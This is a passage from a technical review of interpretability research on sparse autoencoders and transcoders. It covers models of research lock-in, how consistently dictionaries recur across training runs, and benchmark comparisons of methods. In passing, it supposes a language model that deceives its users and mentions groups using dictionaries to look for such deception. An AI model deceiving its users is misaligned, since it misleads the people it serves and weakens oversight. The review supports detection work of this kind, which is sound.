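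Interpretability may well be one of the hard cases. The field is small, many papers study the same few models, and the ranking of two methods can depend on the test. When Google DeepMind's team wrote about its disappointing results with SAEs, everybody could read about them at once. Other groups should probably gather their own evidence before they give up on the method, even if the team was right to publish and its conclusion was correct.

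The simulations assume that people who use the old option learn nothing about the new one. This fits interpretability poorly, because researchers often run two methods side by side. A group that prefers SAEs but includes transcoders as a baseline produces evidence about transcoders. Zollman acknowledges that if work on the old option were informative about the new one, people would still learn about the new one after abandoning it. A rule that researchers report a rival method as a baseline would therefore protect against early abandonment without hiding anyone's results.

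Another poor fit points in the opposite direction. The simulated researchers collect their own data, so their errors are independent. Groups that load the same published dictionary don't have independent errors, and a misleading result can look as if several of them have replicated it. (How much this matters for safety checks is a separate calculation.)

These models also don't support permanent disagreement. In a later paper, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, Zollman (2009) found that either limited information or strongly held initial beliefs can keep a community from settling too early. When both were present, though, diversity lasted indefinitely and the community never converged on the truth. Rosenstock and colleagues regard the need for a period of diversity as one of the more robust results in this literature. That result supports keeping several decomposition methods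 until the evidence shows which is best.

### How an early lead becomes permanent

The researchers in those simulations get nothing from using the same method as everyone else. In interpretability they do, since a popular method has better software, more labels and more people who can answer questions. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modeled what happens when a technology improves as more people adopt it. With research groups in place of his economic agents, the model works as follows:

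1. Groups arrive one at a time in random order. Each chooses method A or B and keeps it.
2. Half of them naturally prefer A and the other half prefer B.
3. Every earlier adopter makes a method more valuable. For a group that prefers B, A is worth $a_S + s\,n_A$ and B is worth $b_S + s\,n_B$, where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of earlier adopters and $s$ is the benefit from each.
4. Such a group therefore chooses A, against its own preference, once A's lead is large enough:

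$$n_A - n_B > \frac{b_S - a_S}{s}$$

Suppose that each group values its preferred method 9 units more than the other, and that each earlier adopter adds 2 units to a method's value. Once A is five adopters ahead, even a group that prefers B will choose A, because A's lead is worth 10 units and the group's preference only 9. Every later group then chooses A too, which Arthur calls lock-in. Until one method leads by five, each new group moves the lead up or down by one, depending on which method it prefers. This random walk eventually gives one method a lead of five. Both methods are equally likely to win at the start, but once A is three ahead, it has an 80% chance of winning.

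The winner can be the worse option. An earlier version of the paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), notes that this can happen without luck if the technologies improve at different rates. For instance, A might start at 10 and gain 1 with each group that adopts it, while B starts at 8 and gains 3. The first group chooses A because it is better at the time, and every later group does so for the same reason. After ten adoptions A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 38 if those ten groups had chosen it.

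Lock-in also becomes harder to undo as A's lead grows. In the example with two kinds of groups, a group that prefers B would need a subsidy of slightly more than 1 unit to choose it when A leads by five, and more than 21 units when A leads by fifteen. A funder who wants to keep a second method alive should therefore subsidize it early, perhaps by releasing a good set of tools for it.

Competing technologies end up sharing the market instead if each becomes less attractive as more people adopt it. Arthur observes that both can also survive if the benefits of adoption level off. He gives the example of two cotton-spinning machines, the ring and the mule, which coexisted into the 1920s because the ring was more efficient but the mule could handle a wider range of cotton. SAEs and transcoders might coexist for a similar reason if each remains better for a different part of the network.

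The formal models' least realistic assumption for interpretability is that each group chooses a method once and for all. A group can run two methods on the same network, and it can change methods with its next project. A dictionary also works only for the network it was trained on, so groups partly face the choice again with each new network. The software, researchers' skills, and tests designed with one method in mind carry over, so lock-in is more plausible for the method than for any particular dictionary. Checking whether lock-in has actually happened requires looking at the record of releases.

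Lock-in isn't always harmful, either. Arthur also describes an island where drivers may use either side of the road. Once enough of them keep to one side, everyone else follows, which is an improvement even if neither side is better. File formats work the same way, but methods are more like engines, because it matters a good deal which one people spent decades improving.

### The dispute about QWERTY

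The standard example of harmful lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces it to Christopher Sholes, who rearranged his typewriter's keys around 1870 to stop the typebars from jamming. By the 1880s other designs had avoided jamming, and the United States probably had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of that decade. Some rival typewriters used an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row had ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these rival machines began to offer QWERTY too.

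David explains this by three conditions:

- *Technical interrelatedness.* A typewriter was useful only with a typist who knew its layout, and touch typing had developed on QWERTY.
- *Economies of scale.* The more QWERTY machines there were, the more it paid to learn QWERTY, and the reverse.
- *Investments that are hard to reverse.* Typists couldn't easily relearn, while manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, so the machines adapted to the typists.

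He concludes that the industry standardized too early and on the wrong system. As evidence that the system was wrong, he cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which switching to the Dvorak keyboard, patented in 1932, repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reexamined the history and the typing experiments and found almost no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, likewise argues that QWERTY and its foreign variants were efficient adaptations to their users' needs. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested experimentally in 2009 whether market participants would stay with an inferior product, and found no case in which they did. It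 is unclear how far this result applies to people who have spent years acquiring a skill.

The critics mostly dispute whether QWERTY was worse than Dvorak. Even if it is as good, switching is still hard and people still choose QWERTY because others use it. But if the best-known case of a harmful standard may not have been harmful, advocates of keeping several methods can't just point to QWERTY. They need evidence that a neglected method would have done better. David himself wrote that his story doesn't establish how much of the world works the same way.

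His three conditions are still a useful checklist. The parts are interrelated, because labels depend on a particular dictionary, and tutorials and analysis code depend on a particular method. They also become more useful as more people use them. The third condition is doubtful. Retraining a dictionary takes computing time, and language models can now write labels automatically, so a group can redo some of this work without relearning anything. Published findings are harder to convert, because somebody would have to repeat the experiments with the new method.

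### Tolerating several systems and having them interact

In all these models, diversity is a temporary stage before the community settles on one approach. In *Is Water H₂O?* (2012), the philosopher of science Hasok Chang argues instead that a science often does better with several systems of practice, even in the long run. He divides the benefits into those of toleration and those of interaction.

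Toleration means letting several systems develop side by side. This insures against one of them failing, which is the benefit Kitcher calculates. It also lets researchers use each system for the problems it handles well, and different systems for different aims. Researchers working in one system don't need to understand the others, or even talk to the people who use them.

The benefits of interaction arise only when people use the systems together. Chang's examples include satellite navigation, which combines Newtonian mechanics for the orbits, quantum mechanics for the atomic clocks and relativity for the corrections. Scientists working in one system can also adopt a result from another without accepting its theory, as Antoine Lavoisier did when he reinterpreted the gas that Joseph Priestley had made and explained in terms of phlogiston. Competition can push the scientists on each side to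 improve their own system.

Chang and Kitcher disagree about phlogiston. Kitcher thinks it was useful that Priestley and a few others kept trying to save the theory, even though it was probably unreasonable of them as individuals. Chang thinks chemists abandoned it too soon and lost some good questions as a result. Chang's view is harder to test, since nobody can rerun the history of chemistry with phlogiston still in use. He also has no formula for when an additional system is no longer worth the effort of setting it up.

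The benefits of interaction require more standardization than the benefits of toleration. If researchers want only toleration, one group can study deception in Qwen3-4B with SAEs and another with transcoders, without needing each other's files. To get the benefits of interaction, the SAE group has to be able to load the transcoder group's latents, run them on the same prompts, and test whether turning down one group's "secrecy" latents changes the other's. That requires common formats, at least some common tests, and a way to match latents across methods.

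## Experiments on whether separately trained dictionaries agree

Latents will be hard to match across methods if they don't match between two runs of the same method. A shared dictionary or vocabulary also needs something stable to refer to. Several groups have therefore trained sets of SAEs on one model, changing only the seed, the dictionary size or the amount of data, and checked how many latents recur. The main figures they report for a change of seed range from about 30% to about 80%, partly because the groups don't all measure the same thing.

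### Two ways to score a match

Every entry in a dictionary is a direction, so researchers compare two entries by the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means the directions are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Activations in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, hold 768 numbers. With that many dimensions, the best match for a random direction among 16,384 other random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.14. Most studies count two entries as the same if their cosine is at least 0.7, which is far above chance but allows an angle of about 45 degrees.

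Since the order of a dictionary is arbitrary, researchers first have to pair up the latents. They can look for the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, or just give each latent its nearest counterpart. In practice this choice makes little difference. The choice of summary makes much more. Song and colleagues, who want consistency to be a main criterion for judging SAEs, average the cosines. Most other groups count the share of latents whose cosine reaches the threshold. If latent $a_i$ in one dictionary of $d$ latents is paired with $a'_i$ in the other, the two measures are

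$$\text{mean score} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} |\cos(a_i, a'_i)|, \qquad \text{shared rate} = \frac{\text{number of } i \text{ with } \cos(a_i, a'_i) \ge 0.7}{d}$$

Suppose a dictionary has three latents, whose best matches in a second run have cosines of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.35. The mean score is 0.70, and the shared rate is 67% because two of the three pass the threshold. If all three cosines were 0.69, the mean would hardly change, but the shared rate would fall to zero. A mean score of 0.80 therefore doesn't imply that 80% of latents recur, and converting either figure into the other requires knowing the distribution of cosines.

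The two measures also indicate different levels of agreement on real dictionaries. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared an SAE trained on 5 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. The mean cosine between paired directions was 0.45, but only 2.2% of the latents counted as shared. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) trained three SAEs on a small model, Pythia-70m. The mean best-match cosine was 0.79, while 64% of latents had a match above 0.7 in both other runs.

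Requiring a match in both runs is strict, because a latent that turns up in half of all runs would pass only about one time in four. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, are strict in a different way. They compare encoder directions as well as decoder directions, and count a latent as shared only if both give the same counterpart, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

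Some evidence suggests that a high cosine identifies the same latent in both dictionaries. Lim, Dasari and colleagues compared when matched latents activated and found a median correlation of 0.90. For the second-best match, the correlation was 0.03 or less. Song and colleagues had a language model describe both latents in each pair and rate the similarity of the descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs around 0.1 averaged 1.7. But a cut-off of 0.7 doesn't suit every model. Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2, after checking which cut-off best separated redundant latents from new ones.

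### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one MLP sublayer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, and only the random starting weights differed. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, shared 30%.

Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M, for a total of nine, to test whether two runs were too few and each had found a different part of one large set of latents. If so, further runs should soon stop finding new ones. With nine runs, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE still had no match in any of the other eight. This share was falling slowly as runs were added, and the best-fitting curve leveled off above zero.

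Some of the latents without a match were still interpretable. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well (a score of 0.87 out of 1). The closest latent in the other SAE activated on characters inside non-English words. A group that worked with that other SAE might reasonably conclude that the model has no feature for such citations.

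Song and colleagues reported a much more encouraging-looking mean score of 0.80 for their best SAEs on the same model. But they used the residual stream instead of an MLP sublayer, and half as many latents. They also tried a range of training settings for each type of SAE and kept the one with the highest score, so 0.80 is close to the best they could get, not what a typical user should expect. In their comparison of two runs, about 83% of pairs had a cosine above 0.58, so the shared rate at 0.7 can't have been higher than about 83%.

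Common latents were also more similar across runs than rare ones, which the overall average doesn't show. The average similarity was 0.96 for the 33 most active latents and 0.51 for the 127 least active. Safety researchers may care most about the rare ones, since a model that deceives its users presumably does so in a small fraction of ordinary text.

### When theory says that runs should agree

The uniqueness theorem that Song and colleagues rely on guarantees that two SAEs learn the same dictionary if they reconstruct a rich enough set of examples exactly, with only a few latents active at a time, and no two combinations of so few latents produce the same activation. The theorem also assumes that both SAEs have as many latents as the data have true directions.

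On synthetic data that closely met the conditions, with 16 true directions and 16 SAE latents, the TopK SAEs scored about 0.97. An SAE with the older L1 penalty recovered the true directions much less well, scoring 0.63 against them.

Nobody knows the right SAE size for a real language model. Song and colleagues tested what happens when the size is wrong. With 80 true directions and 160 latents, each SAE still found the true directions (0.95), but two SAEs agreed with each other less well (0.77) because different runs used the spare latents differently. With 800 true directions and only 80 latents, the SAEs couldn't represent every direction and different runs left out different ones, so agreement fell to 0.60. If some topics are much more common in the data than others, one SAE can have too many latents for the common topics and too few for the rare ones.

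The theorem also assumes that training finds the best solution, which it often doesn't. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to the many local optima of SAE training, which are solutions that no small adjustment can improve even though a better one exists elsewhere. Ghosh and colleagues prove a related result for SAEs trained on different amounts of data. As the data grow, two such SAEs converge on the same latents, but only if training comes close to the best solution. The result also requires that all the best solutions contain the same latents, which is roughly what researchers want to establish.

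### Unstable latents and the regions they share

When two runs fail to match, they may have found unrelated things or described the same thing in different ways. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment on this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated the probability that each latent reappears in another run, which averaged about 0.75. Around 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

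The unstable latents were active less often than the stable ones, and most of them responded to superficial things such as punctuation or word fragments. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off a random sample of unstable latents, four times as many as in the test of stable latents to make up for their lower activity. The reconstruction and the model's predictions still barely changed.

Together, the unstable latents still lay mostly in a limited region of the space of possible directions, and this region was much the same from one seed to the next. For example, suppose the network uses a flat plane within a larger space. Any two perpendicular directions in the plane are enough to describe every point on it. One run might produce north and east, and another northeast and northwest. Both pairs describe the same plane, but each direction in one pair is 45 degrees from the nearest direction in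 the other.

Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial example of this kind, with 80 directions spread through a 32-dimensional space and 20 more confined to a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs found similar regions for them. Shared regions can therefore produce unstable latents, but Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

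This affects what a vocabulary should name. If a model represents shades of secrecy in a plane, two groups could argue at length about whether "hiding a password" and "keeping a confidence" are the right two entries. It might be better to name the whole plane and treat the individual directions as coordinates. No published dictionary has to work this way, and an ordinary SAE provides only the individual directions.

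In one control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Automatically written descriptions of the latents could still score well, but the share of stable latents fell sharply. A plausible label is therefore weak evidence that a latent would reappear in another training run.

### Which kind of SAE is most consistent?

Experiments disagree about which type of SAE is most consistent across separate training runs. Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs were the most consistent and that SAEs with an L1 penalty did worse. Paulo and Belrose found the reverse, even when they controlled for sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues also found the reverse on GPT-2, where SAEs with an L1 penalty had 81% stable latents and almost no unstable ones, while TopK SAEs had 52% stable and 10% unstable.

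Song and colleagues attribute their result to the many latents in their L1 SAEs that almost never activated, which lowered the average over the whole dictionary. This may explain part of the conflict, since an experiment that excluded such latents, or produced fewer of them in training, could rank the two types differently. But the studies also used different models, data and settings, and nobody has run them all under one protocol.

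In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, the L1 SAE was more stable but explained less of the variation in the activations, 83% compared with 89% for the TopK SAE at about the same sparsity. Groups that adopt a standard have to decide how much reconstruction accuracy to give up for a dictionary that is easier to reproduce.

Three of the studies also found that TopK SAEs become less consistent as more latents are allowed to be active at once (as $k$ rises). Lim, Dasari and colleagues found that 64% of latents were stable at $k = 64$, 56% at $k = 128$, and only 3% at $k = 256$. Most latents at $k = 256$ never activated, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable.

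### Changing the size of the dictionary or the amount of data

A larger dictionary can capture information that a smaller one misses, as well as adding detail. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with sizes from 768 to 98,304 latents. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. To test whether these latents were new, the researchers added latents from the larger SAE to the smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Latents without a close match tended to reduce the error, so they carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. Latents with a close match tended to increase it, because the combined SAE counted the same information twice.

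For instance, the larger SAE had a latent for the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error was 2.70 on tokens where the "make sure" latent was inactive and 3.29 where it was active. The larger SAE's error also rose on tokens where the latent was active, but only half as much.

The two SAEs also started from different random weights, so some of the 657 might have been missing even if the SAEs had been the same size. The different starting weights are probably a small part of the explanation. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier work on GPT-2, with fairly small SAEs and an L1 penalty, found that more than 90% of latents were shared between seeds.

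Leask and colleagues broke the latents of a large dictionary into simpler ones by training a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of the first. The second SAE had to describe each direction as a mixture of about four entries from a list of 2,304. They then gave a language model the descriptions of the entries in a mixture and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. However, the mixtures accounted for only 55% of the variation in the original directions. So the entries of a small dictionary explain a good deal about those of a large one, but translating between the two would lose a lot.

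The effect of the amount of training data is harder to notice. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million. For one common variant of the TopK SAE, the shared rate rose from 2% to 17% to 29%. Reconstruction stayed close to that of the full SAE, and several other standard scores barely changed with the amount of data. A group could therefore train an SAE on little data, see that it passes the usual tests, and not realize that nearly all its latents would change with more data.

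These runs may have used the same seed. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, the latent has the same number in both dictionaries (2782 in one pair, 1507 in the other), which would be very unlikely if the starting weights had been different. If the seed was the same, the low figures come from differences in the data alone, and changing the seed as well could lower them further.

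Longer training reduces instability only up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable latents fell at first, then leveled off at about 8%. One would expect this plateau if some latents are unstable because several descriptions fit equally well, since more data would not favor any one of them.

### The most important latents can be the least reproducible

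Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with several seeds on each of ten language models. In most of the models, the most important latents were less likely than others to recur across seeds. They measured a latent's importance by how much worse the model predicts text when that latent is set to zero in the SAE's reconstruction. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random.

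The cause is that many language models produce a few extremely large activation values on certain tokens, often the first one in a text. These values help attention heads assign their attention somewhere when no token is useful to them. Because the values are so large, most of the variance in the activations lies along a single direction, called the first principal component. In the middle layers that Delisle and Tan examined, this direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance.

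An SAE could represent the dominant direction with a single latent, but TopK training doesn't particularly favor this. For example, suppose the activation is 100 units along the first of three axes, $(100, 0, 0)$. One run might learn two latents with the directions $(0.5, 0.87, 0)$ and $(0.5, -0.87, 0)$. With both at strength 100, they sum to the activation because their components along the second axis cancel. Another run might learn $(0.5, 0, 0.87)$ and $(0.5, 0, -0.87)$, which reconstruct the activation equally well. The cosine between any latent in the first run and any latent in the second is 0.25, so none match.

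The same example explains why these latents look so important. Setting one of the first pair to zero leaves $(50, -87, 0)$. This removes half of the signal and leaves a large sideways error that the missing latent used to cancel. The model's predictions get worse, mostly because of this uncancelled error. Delisle and Tan checked this by removing only the sideways part of each top latent, which left the dominant direction intact. In four of the affected models, this caused 88% to 100% of the original damage.

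Delisle and Tan call these latents tiles. Each model had 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of the active dictionary, and at most 2.6% of them recurred in another run. Some dictionaries also contained a latent that pointed almost exactly along the dominant direction, and that latent recurred every time.

Their main fix is to subtract the dominant direction from the activations before training the SAE, so that the SAE has no dominant direction to tile, and add it back afterwards. The table below gives the shared rates for five of the ten models.

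| Model | Variance along the dominant direction | Top 50 before | Top 50 after | All latents before | All latents after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5% | 73.0% | 46.6% | 44.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 6.0% | 92.0% | 62.9% | 58.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6.0% | 99.5% | 47.8% | 61.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 39.5% | 94.5% | 66.2% | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 92.0% | 94.5% | 58.1% | 60.6% |

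The repair raised sharing among the top 50 latents to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. The two Gemma models, where the dominant direction is weaker, never had the problem. The repair puts more reproducible latents at the top of the ranking, but it doesn't make the whole dictionary reproducible. Overall sharing changed much less, staying between 44% and 68% and falling slightly in GPT-2.

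An easier repair, which works on an existing dictionary, is to leave out of the ranking any latents that point partly along the dominant direction. This excludes between 0.7% and 4% of the active latents, and between 77.5% and 96% of the new top 50 recur. Both repairs show that single latents have smaller effects than the original ranking suggested. In GPT-2, the average damage from removing a top-50 latent was about seven times smaller after either repair.

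The finding depends on how researchers measure importance. Setting a latent to zero is a drastic intervention, and Delisle and Tan also tried replacing its value, wherever it was active, with another value it typically takes. In GPT-2, 83% of the top 50 then recurred without any repair, so the original result for that model is largely an effect of setting latents to zero. In Pythia-1.4B, only 27.5% recurred under the gentler method, and the repair raised this to 95.5%. Many studies rank latents by setting them to zero, so the original result still describes a risk in common practice. The imagined second group from the first section could end up with a list of tiles if it looked for deception this way.

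This result is compatible with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable latents have little effect on GPT-2, because tiles are so few. They measured the effect of random samples from all the unstable latents, so a few dozen tiles would barely affect their result, whereas Delisle and Tan looked at the very top of the ranking. When Delisle and Tan considered the whole dictionary, they found in every model that more important latents were slightly more likely to recur.

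The dominant direction also distorts the usual measure of reconstruction. Suppose it accounts for 99% of the variance, and an SAE reproduces it perfectly but misses 30% of everything else. The SAE will then appear to explain 99.7% of the variance. In general, if $w$ is the dominant direction's share and the SAE reproduces that direction almost exactly,

$$\frac{\text{unexplained share of everything else}}{\text{unexplained share overall}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w}$$

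Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Reporting only the total variance explained would hide this gap. The size of the gap in published dictionaries depends on how their makers prepared the data. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the unexplained share of total variance and the unexplained share outside the dominant direction were within about 5% of each other. For Gemma Scope 2, the error outside the dominant direction was about twice the reported figure.

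The overall sharing rates in this study are probably somewhat low. Delisle and Tan trained on 5 million tokens from Wikipedia and found that about 47% of GPT-2's latents recurred. Gerasimov and colleagues used the same threshold and $k$ but trained on a billion tokens of web text, and found that about 75% recurred. They also examined a neighboring layer and gave every run its data in the same order. Their dictionaries were five times as large, which usually lowers agreement, so the additional training data is a likely reason theirs agreed more.

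### What a common recipe can and can't repair

Researchers could agree on one architecture, dictionary size, value of $k$, dataset and treatment of the dominant direction. This would remove the disagreements that come from different dictionary sizes and amounts of data. It could also rule out settings known to work badly, such as a $k$ of 256 on a very small model.

The runs in the seed experiments already followed a common recipe. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim, Dasari and colleagues even gave all their runs the same data in the same order, which the last group warns probably makes seeds easier to match. The shares of latents that these groups report as recurring (30%, 42% or 75%) therefore show how much agreement there is when every run follows the same recipe, under conditions somewhat more favorable than two separate laboratories would have.

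Researchers could instead design a training recipe specifically to increase agreement. Delisle and Tan added a penalty on the size of the activations to their TopK SAEs. In the toy example, the pair of tiles needs a total activation of 200 where one well-aligned latent needs 100, so the penalty favors the aligned latent. On GPT-2, a moderate penalty raised sharing among the top 50 latents from 6% to 95%, and overall sharing from 46% to 57%, with practically no loss of reconstruction quality.

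Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Pythia-1.4B with two seeds and raised the penalty until the two runs shared 93% of all latents. Only about eight latents were then active at a time, down from 64, and the SAE missed more than half of the variance outside the dominant direction, up from 23%. Two runs will agree quite well if both describe very little, so a standard that rewarded consistency without also checking reconstruction would push people towards such dictionaries.

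Fixing the seed as well would make the runs agree almost by definition, without showing which latents depend on that seed. A shared seed can also create false agreement. Another group had reported that latents from neighboring layers matched well in the Gemma Scope collection. Google DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used one seed for every SAE in that collection, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that this was partly responsible for the match.

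Pooling many runs is more promising. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and estimated how often each one reappears across runs. They then built a new dictionary of the usual size from the 16,384 most reliable latents and trained it briefly. It had far fewer unstable latents than an ordinary SAE, reconstructed nearly as accurately, and did about as well on standard tests. A modest number of runs gave most of the benefit. Training a few extra SAEs seems worthwhile for a reference artifact that hundreds of people will use.

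But pooling selects the latents that training finds reliably, and these tend to be the common ones. It would drop a rare latent found in one run in twenty, even if that latent corresponded to something real that an auditor would want to know about. Where several sets of directions describe the same region equally well, pooling can favor the set that training finds most often or leave the region poorly covered, but it can't show that the network uses one set and not another. The brief training at the end also made some of the selected latents less reliable, apparently because less stable directions help with reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues showed only that this construction can avoid a trade-off between stability and reconstruction, not that ordinary training can.

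The simplest standard is a single published dictionary that everybody uses. This makes results comparable, but it doesn't show that the same latents would appear if somebody trained the dictionary again. Even if latent 4,000 would not reappear, ten groups could load the file, set that latent to zero and see the same large effect, because they would all be testing the same dictionary.

Publishers of dictionaries could release versions trained from several seeds, or attach to each latent an estimate of how often it recurs across seeds. Lim, Dasari and colleagues found a way to make a rough estimate from one run, using six easily computed statistics such as how often a latent activates and how much it contributes to reconstruction. Given one stable and one unstable latent, their method ranks the stable one higher about 87% of the time. The most useful single statistic was how close a latent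 lies to its nearest neighbors in the same dictionary. Latents with close neighbors recurred more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues' method also works on models it wasn't fitted to. A version fitted on Pythia-70m did nearly as well on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2, it ranked pairs correctly 77% of the time after they rescaled the statistics for that model, but did worse than chance without rescaling. They have tried it only on TopK SAEs in the middle layers of fairly small models, so training a second dictionary is still the more reliable check for a large published one.

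## Experiments that compare methods on the same tests

A method that produced the same dictionary on every run would still be a poor standard if another method worked better. Since early 2025, researchers have run the same tests on SAEs, transcoders and simpler tools, often using the same model. If one method performed best on almost every test, the field could standardize on it and lose little.

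### Eight tests for SAEs

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison of SAE designs, *SAEBench*. They trained more than 200 SAEs, with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents and an L0 of 20 to 1,000, on the middle layers of two models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. Most earlier work judged a new design by how well it reconstructed activations at a given L0. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dictionary of unlimited size could do this perfectly with one active latent at a time, without explaining anything.

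Their suite keeps reconstruction as one test among eight.

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can predict where a latent activates from a short description of it |
| Sparse probing | Whether one latent, or a few, can pick out a labeled concept such as positive sentiment |
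| Absorption | How often a general latent ("starts with S") stays off because a more specific one is on |
| RAVEL | Whether an edit can move Paris to Japan without changing the language Parisians speak |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether switching off a few latents stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether switching off the latents for one class leaves the other classes alone |
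| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of hazardous biology and nothing else |

The most successful design was the Matryoshka SAE, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. The smaller dictionaries have to reconstruct activations by themselves, which discourages broad latents from splitting into narrow ones. At the usual values of L0, this design led on five of the eight tests. It reconstructed activations less well than TopK SAEs did, so anyone choosing a design by reconstruction would have rejected it.

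As dictionaries grew, they reconstructed activations better and their latents became easier to describe. But most designs also got worse at avoiding absorption and removing spurious correlations, with the Matryoshka SAE as the main exception.

Matryoshka SAEs therefore look like a good default for isolating concepts, but their advantage isn't broad enough to justify dropping the other methods. Above an L0 of 200 they often had no advantage. The original SAE design, which uses an L1 penalty, was the worst at reconstruction but had the best score for probing with a single latent. On Pythia-160M, the Matryoshka advantage at removing spurious correlations disappeared. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that such a small model represents professions and demographics too weakly for the test to work. That is plausible, but it means the ranking depends heavily on results from Gemma 2 2B.

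They also found that no single L0 was best, though 50 to 150 was a reasonable compromise. They declined to combine the eight scores into one because any weighting would be arbitrary. Researchers who want to standardize on the best SAE have to specify what they want to use it for.

### SAEs against transcoders

*SAEBench* compared SAEs only with other SAEs. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* compared them with transcoders, using MLP sublayers in four models with up to two billion parameters. The paper also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds an ordinary linear map alongside the sparse part:

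$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{skip}\,x + b_2$$

The linear map handles whatever part of the MLP's work a linear map can do, so the latents only have to handle the rest.

One of the main measures was detection, a form of the automated interpretability test. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions and the percentage by which the network's prediction loss rose when the tool replaced the MLP's output. All rows use $k = 32$.

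| Model | Detection, SAE | Detection, skip transcoder | Loss increase, SAE | Loss increase, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 70.2 | 80.9 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-410M | 72.7 | 83.8 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7 | 79.4 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.8 | 79.6 | 1.60 | 0.53 |

Skip transcoders performed best in every comparison in the table. The gap in detection is large for this literature. For comparison, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reported little discernible difference in human ratings of latents from three SAE designs.

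On Pythia-160M, the latents of ordinary transcoders were much easier to describe than those of SAEs (78.7% against 70.2%), but transcoders raised the loss by 1.23%, compared with 1.10% for SAEs. At $k = 64$ the gap in loss was wider, 1.46% against 0.79%. The skip connection removed this disadvantage by moving some of the computation into a linear map whose interpretation was left to future work, so some of the improvement in accuracy comes from a part of the tool that nobody has explained yet.

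The paper's recommendation is also narrower than its title. It advises researchers to replace SAEs trained on MLP outputs with skip transcoders, and suggests that anyone training several tools on one model consider transcoders instead of residual-stream SAEs. Transcoders and SAEs performed about equally on sparse probing and absorption. The researchers did not test circuit tracing, the task transcoders are supposed to be best at. Lieberum and colleagues, who trained transcoders for *Gemma Scope*, listed as an open problem whether transcoders could find circuits that hold for every input.

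### SAEs against simple probes

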